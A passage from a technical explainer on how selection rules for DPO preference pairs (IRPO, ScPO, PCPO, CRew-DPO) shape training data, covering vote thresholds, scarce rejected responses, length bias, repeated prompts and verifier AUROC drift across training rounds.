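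The newer *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much less benefit. The rejected responses came from Qwen3 0.6B, and the chosen ones from either Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 32B. In five sets of results, the average change across benchmarks ranged from −1.02% to +1.64% with the 4B model and from −0.14% to +0.67% with the 32B model, so a far stronger chosen model made the results steadier but hardly better. To check whether the prompts were a poor match for the trained models, the researchers also tried a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the prompts designed for it, and concluded that a mismatch was not the cause.

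## How the selection rule changes the training data

A selection rule determines which problems appear in the training data, how many pairs each problem supplies, and which responses make up each pair. The table applies four rules to the invented pool, where responses r1 to r3 are right and r4 to r8 are wrong.

| Rule | Pairs from this pool | Answers in the pairs | Problems that supply no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
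| IRPO | Any of 15, up to a fixed number | Right over wrong | All responses right, or all wrong |
| ScPO | One: r4, r5, r6 or r7 over r8 | Wrong over wrong | Too few votes for any answer, or all responses agree |
| PCPO | Five: each of r4 to r8 with its best-matching right response | Right over wrong | All responses right, or all wrong |
| CRew-DPO | The widest confidence gaps among all 15, starting with r1 over r8 | Right over wrong | All responses right, or all wrong |

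The three rules that use gold answers drop the same problems, except that IRPO keeps the unsolved ones on GSM8K by using human-written solutions. But the rules don't take the same number of pairs from each problem they keep. These are the numbers of pairs from a problem with eight responses, assuming that IRPO takes ten pairs per problem and repeats some if there are fewer than ten.

| Right responses | IRPO | PCPO | Pairs that CRew-DPO can rank |
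|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

PCPO over-represents hard problems. It usually uses sixteen responses per problem. If the model solves a problem only once, that problem supplies fifteen pairs, all with the same chosen response, while a problem it solves fifteen times supplies one pair. Right answers to rarely solved problems are also the most likely to be correct by luck, so PCPO repeats the least trustworthy chosen responses most often. The pair score may offset some of this by giving dissimilar pairs less weight.

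CRew-DPO draws 30 responses per problem, so any problem with both right and wrong answers has at least 29 possible pairs, enough to fill its quota of ten or fifteen. It favors certain responses within each problem. In the invented pool, r1 is the chosen response in five of the ten pairs with the widest gaps, while r3 is chosen in only one or two.

ScPO takes one pair per problem, but its vote-based weights favor problems on which most of the model's answers agree. These tend to be the easier problems, whereas PCPO emphasizes the harder ones in the same set.

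### What a vote threshold removes

Prasad and colleagues tried four values of ScPO's vote threshold on MATH, training Llama-3 8B for one round with each. The accuracy gap in the table is the percentage of chosen responses that are right minus the same percentage for rejected ones.

| Threshold (share of votes) | Votes needed out of 8 | Accuracy gap | Pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 14.46 |
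| 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 6.7K | 15.44 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 44 | 2.4K | 16.34 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57 | 1.8K | 17.36 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 68 | 0.7K | 14.76 |

Multiplying the accuracy gap by the number of pairs gives how many more pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one than the reverse. This surplus is about 1,200, 1,060, 1,030 and 480, from the lowest threshold to the highest. Raising the threshold to 0.5 therefore loses little of the useful signal, while it cuts the other pairs from about 5,500 to 800. Raising it to 0.7 halves the surplus, which would explain why accuracy peaks at 0.5. This calculation assumes that the gap also holds for model-written problems, which have no gold answers.

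The amount of training is another possible explanation. Prasad and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data with sixteen pairs per update, which allows about 4,200 updates at the lowest threshold but only about 440 at the highest. They suspect that the fewer than 700 pairs left at the highest threshold don't provide enough data or variety for a model of this size. Lee and colleagues did improve a model with 1,000 pairs selected by judged quality, but they used a different model and much stronger responses.

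The threshold also affects the two problem sets very differently. Each set had 6.7K training problems, and the table shows how many of them supplied pairs for Llama-3 8B.

| Source of pairs | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO, training problems | 5.3K | 1.4K | 0.6K | 1.2K |
| ScPO, model-written problems | 0 | 5.1K | 1.2K | 2.5K |
| IRPO with gold answers | 4.4K | 5.7K | 2.7K | 3.0K |
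| Reward-model scores | 5.5K | 4.4K | 6.4K | 6.5K |

On MATH, ScPO's vote kept only 9% of the training problems in the first round. IRPO, which uses gold answers, could use more than four times as many, because one correct response is enough however the other answers split. Model-written problems offset part of ScPO's shortfall, but they had to pass the same vote. The resulting dataset probably leaned toward problems the model could already solve.

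On GSM8K, ScPO kept about 900 more problems than IRPO. Most of the extra problems were probably ones where every sampled answer was wrong, which IRPO has to skip. A larger dataset can therefore mean that the selection rule accepts worse pairs.

The drop from 5.3K to 1.4K GSM8K problems in ScPO's second round is harder to explain. A shortage of rejected responses can't be the whole reason, because LMSI uses the same vote but needs no rejected responses, and its count still fell from 5.3K to 1.1K. With Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell much less, from 6.7K to 5.5K.

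The source of the problems can matter as well as their number. In a third round on GSM8K, 8.7K pairs from the training problems gave 64.21% accuracy, while a smaller set of 5.8K pairs based on the test problems, without their answers, gave 65.35%. The difference is only about 15 test problems, and training on the test problems gives an obvious advantage.

### Why rejected responses become scarce

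Training makes a model's answers more alike. Prasad and colleagues found that the vote share of the most common answer rose after each round of ScPO on GSM8K, MATH and ZebraLogic. They suggest three causes: the model becomes more accurate, preference training generally reduces variety, and ScPO trains single responses to match the vote.

For a rule based on gold answers, the effect on the supply of pairs is easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then $n$ responses include both a right and a wrong one with probability

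$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With eight responses, this probability is 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but 34% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. Training a weak model can therefore increase the number of usable problems, as it did for IRPO in the table above, while training a strong one reduces it. Drawing 30 responses raises the probability from 34% to 79% at $p$ = 0.95, but at $p$ = 0.99 it is still only 26%.

On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues capped the total at about 60,000 pairs per round to keep the amount of data roughly constant. On MATH, with 20 responses and up to 15 pairs per problem, they got about 75,000 pairs.

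On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because many questions no longer drew any wrong answers. The training set had 7,700 questions, each allowed up to 20 pairs. If each remaining question supplied all 20, the last round used only about 250 questions. That round added just 0.5 points of accuracy, possibly in part because it used so few questions.

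Both groups raised the sampling temperature to get more mistakes. Pang and colleagues used the higher temperature for every response in later rounds, while Prasad and colleagues sampled their main eight responses at 0.7 and only the eight extra ones at 1.2.

The second approach may make the chosen and rejected responses differ in style as well as in their answers, because text sampled at a higher temperature contains more unlikely words. DPO could then widen the margin between them by making odd wording less likely, without correcting any reasoning. Prasad and colleagues did not compare pairs with and without the extra responses.

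The preference data for LLM-jp-4, a released model, have a similar shortage. For most prompts, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the judge scored the best response at least 2 points out of 10 above the worst. For safety prompts, scored out of 5, they required the best response to score above 3 and at least 1 point above the worst. The final datasets had 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

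The prompts specified low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The table gives the number of pairs from four of the prompt sources for the smaller model.

| Prompt source | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Math-v2 (mathematics) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 874 |
| LLMC Math Dataset (Japanese school mathematics) | 2,251 | 1,200 | 478 |
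| FLAN (mixed tasks) | 4,729 | 4,101 | 2,093 |
| Nemotron-IF-Chat-v1 (conversation) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Unlike conversation pairs, mathematics pairs became scarce at high effort. The most likely reason is that the model usually reached the right answer when it reasoned for longer, so its four responses got similar scores. The limit of 64,000 tokens per response may also have removed some pairs. A lack of prompts is an unlikely cause, since the earlier supervised training had more than 27,000 Nemotron mathematics examples at each effort level. Because of this scarcity, the model learned about mathematics from the preference data mainly through its shorter reasoning.

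The larger model yielded even fewer pairs from the Japanese mathematics set, 1,328 at low effort and 324 at high. A fixed minimum lead shifts the data toward whatever a model still does inconsistently. That may be useful, but the same prompts and thresholds then produce a different mix for every model.

### How often PCPO picks the nearest response

In Yang and colleagues' data, PCPO chose the nearest correct response by edit distance in 50.2% of the final pairs and the second nearest in 20%. Its choice was among the nearest five in 95.4% of pairs, so they suggest the method could consider five candidates instead of eight.

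These figures probably overstate how well edit distance predicts PCPO's choice. If a problem has only one right response, PCPO has to choose it, and it is automatically the nearest. Such problems also supply the most pairs. To find out how often token probabilities affect the choice, Yang and colleagues would need to exclude the pairs with only one candidate.

Most pairs that PCPO selects consist of a wrong response and one of the right responses closest to it in wording. A wrong response that uses an unusual method is still paired with a right response, however poor the match, because PCPO has no minimum score. The pair's low weight reduces its influence on training but doesn't remove it.

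### Length as an unintended signal

Many scores that don't measure length still favor long or short responses. Factual precision, the share of a response's claims that are true, favors short ones, because a model can raise it by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. A response with 9 true claims out of 10 scores 0.9, while one with 30 out of 40 scores 0.75, despite having more than three times as many true claims. PCPO's score favors long responses, because a longer correct response has more tokens that can match. Judge models also tend to give longer responses higher scores.

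If either the chosen or the rejected responses are usually longer, DPO can learn the difference in length instead of the intended one. The log-ratio sums the changes over all tokens, so lowering the log-probability by 0.01 per token lowers the total by 2 for a 200-token response and by 10 for a 1,000-token one. When the rejected responses are usually longer, making long responses slightly less likely is an easy way to widen the margin.

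Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this when they built pairs for answers to factual questions. They drew ten responses to each of about 4,000 questions and used VeriScore, a tool that splits a response into separate claims and checks them against web searches. For each question, they chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, subject to two conditions:

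- The difference in precision had to be greater than 0.1.
- The chosen response's length had to be within 10% of the rejected one's.

They dropped questions with no such pair, but still had 3,700 pairs, so the length limit cost them few questions.

They used the pairs to train a Llama 3.1 8B model with DPO, after it had already gone through supervised training on factual reasoning. Average precision on six test sets rose from 55.9% to 67.8%. The number of true claims per response also rose, from 17.5 to 25.7, so the model did not become more precise by saying less. But the share of its replies that a judge preferred to the original Llama model's fell from 51.0% before DPO to 37.8% afterwards.

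Matching the lengths removed one shortcut but left others. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with precision as the only reward, some facts in the model's answers were less relevant to the question, and DPO may have had the same effect. They say the length limit helped avoid overly short answers, but give no results without it.

The length limit for LLM-jp-4 is looser, allowing the longer answer to be up to 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. If the rejected answer has 1,000 tokens, the chosen one can have between 667 and 1,500, compared with 900 to 1,100 under Chen and colleagues' rule. Because the limit covers only final answers, the reasoning before them can still differ greatly in length, and DPO trains on that reasoning too. Liu and colleagues told the judge not to penalize differences in reasoning length, which may reduce the problem. They did not test the effect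 of either the length limit or the minimum score gap.

A length limit doesn't suit every rule. CAT, for example, marks the shorter of two correct responses as preferred, so a tight limit would remove the pairs the model learns most from.

### Many pairs from few prompts

A developer who has too few prompts can make several pairs from each one. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) set up a small example with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. The model sees the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and has to write the other eleven. Shakespeare's own lines are always the chosen response, and a continuation by the model is the rejected one.

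They sampled ten continuations per sonnet and kept those with a moderate character-level overlap with the original, which removed both broken text and near-copies. They then built three sets of pairs:

| Prompts | Rejected responses per prompt | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnets also used in supervised training | The one least like the original | 97 |
| Sonnets held back from supervised training | The one least like the original | 65 |
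| The same held-back sonnets | Up to five | 325 |

The third set has five times as many pairs as the second but no new sonnets or chosen responses. It can show the model more ways to fail, but it repeats each of Shakespeare's continuations five times. If the loss includes an NLL term, the model is also trained five times as often to reproduce them, which increases the risk that it memorizes them.

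Feng and Yang compared new examples with repetition directly on another task. They trained GPT-2 for about 15 minutes per run to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing. Two passes over 283,000 examples gave 86.8% accuracy, while ten passes over a tenth of that data gave 83.3%. These were labeled examples rather than preference pairs, but the result favors adding prompts over repeating them.

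In IRPO, doubling the number of pairs per GSM8K problem raised first-round accuracy by 1.7 points, about a third of the gain from a second round with fresh responses.

Each pair counts equally in training by default, so a prompt that supplies 20 pairs has 20 times the influence of a prompt that supplies one. Developers can avoid this by dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt. Otherwise, a rule that seems to improve results by choosing better responses may instead improve them by giving certain problems more weight.

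### A score that picks good responses can still build poor pairs

Researchers often judge a score by using it to pick one response from several. That test depends only on which response ranks first, but a preference pair also depends on which response is rejected.

Suppose a score ranks the invented pool with r1 first, then the five wrong responses, then r2 and r3. Its top response is right, so it passes the test. But its highest and lowest responses, r1 and r3, are both right, so training the model to prefer r1 over r3 would make a correct solution less likely. Only 5 of the 15 possible pairings of a right and a wrong response are in the correct order. Conversely, if a pool has one right response and seven wrong ones, a score that ranks the right one second puts six of the seven pairings in the correct order, but its top response is wrong.

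AUROC depends on all of these pairings, so it is a more direct test of a score for building pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found that a verifier's AUROC does not always reflect how well it picks the best response. On a task about engines, the AUROC of a classifier trained to predict overall success did not collapse, but when the classifier picked the best of several responses, it captured only 49% to 60% of the possible improvement over a random pick. A verifier with two separate scores, one used as a gate, captured 90% to 94%.

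They also found that a score can stop working as the model improves. They tested a verifier on GSM8K before and after DPO. One of its scores checked whether the answer was in the required box.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success of a random response | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Success of the verifier's pick from 16 | 73.4% | 67.3% |
| At least one success among 16 | 87.2% | 93.3% |
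| AUROC of the format score for overall success | 0.919 | 0.506 |

Before DPO, selecting with the verifier achieved 76% of the possible improvement over a random pick, but afterwards it achieved only 9%. The format score still checked the format as well as before, but the model had learned to use the box, so nearly all of its remaining failures had another cause.

The AUROC for overall success is an average over two kinds of failure:

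$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{format}}+q\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format. $A_{\text{format}}$ measures how well the score separates successes from responses with the wrong format, and $A_{\text{other}}$ measures how well it separates successes from failures with the right format. Before DPO, $q$ was 0.16, $A_{\text{format}}$ was 0.997 and $A_{\text{other}}$ was 0.507, which gives an average of 0.919. After DPO, $A_{\text{format}}$ was 0.995 and $A_{\text{other}}$ was 0.489, but $q$ had risen to 0.96, so the average fell to about chance.

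Ranking responses by this format score would correctly label about 92% of pairs with one success and one failure before DPO, but only about half afterwards. A score therefore needs checking on each round's responses, preferably against each kind of mistake separately. Correctness filtering avoids the false labels, but a score used on top of it can still become less useful in the same way.

Building a new score from the latest responses is risky because they may contain few examples of mistakes the model has stopped making. Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a verifier on such data made it worse at recognizing those mistakes elsewhere, and that keeping some of the old failures prevented this. Preference data can also lose old mistakes when each round's pairs replace the previous ones. IRPO trains only on the current round's pairs, and Pang and colleagues suggest that reusing earlier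 pairs might improve the results further.
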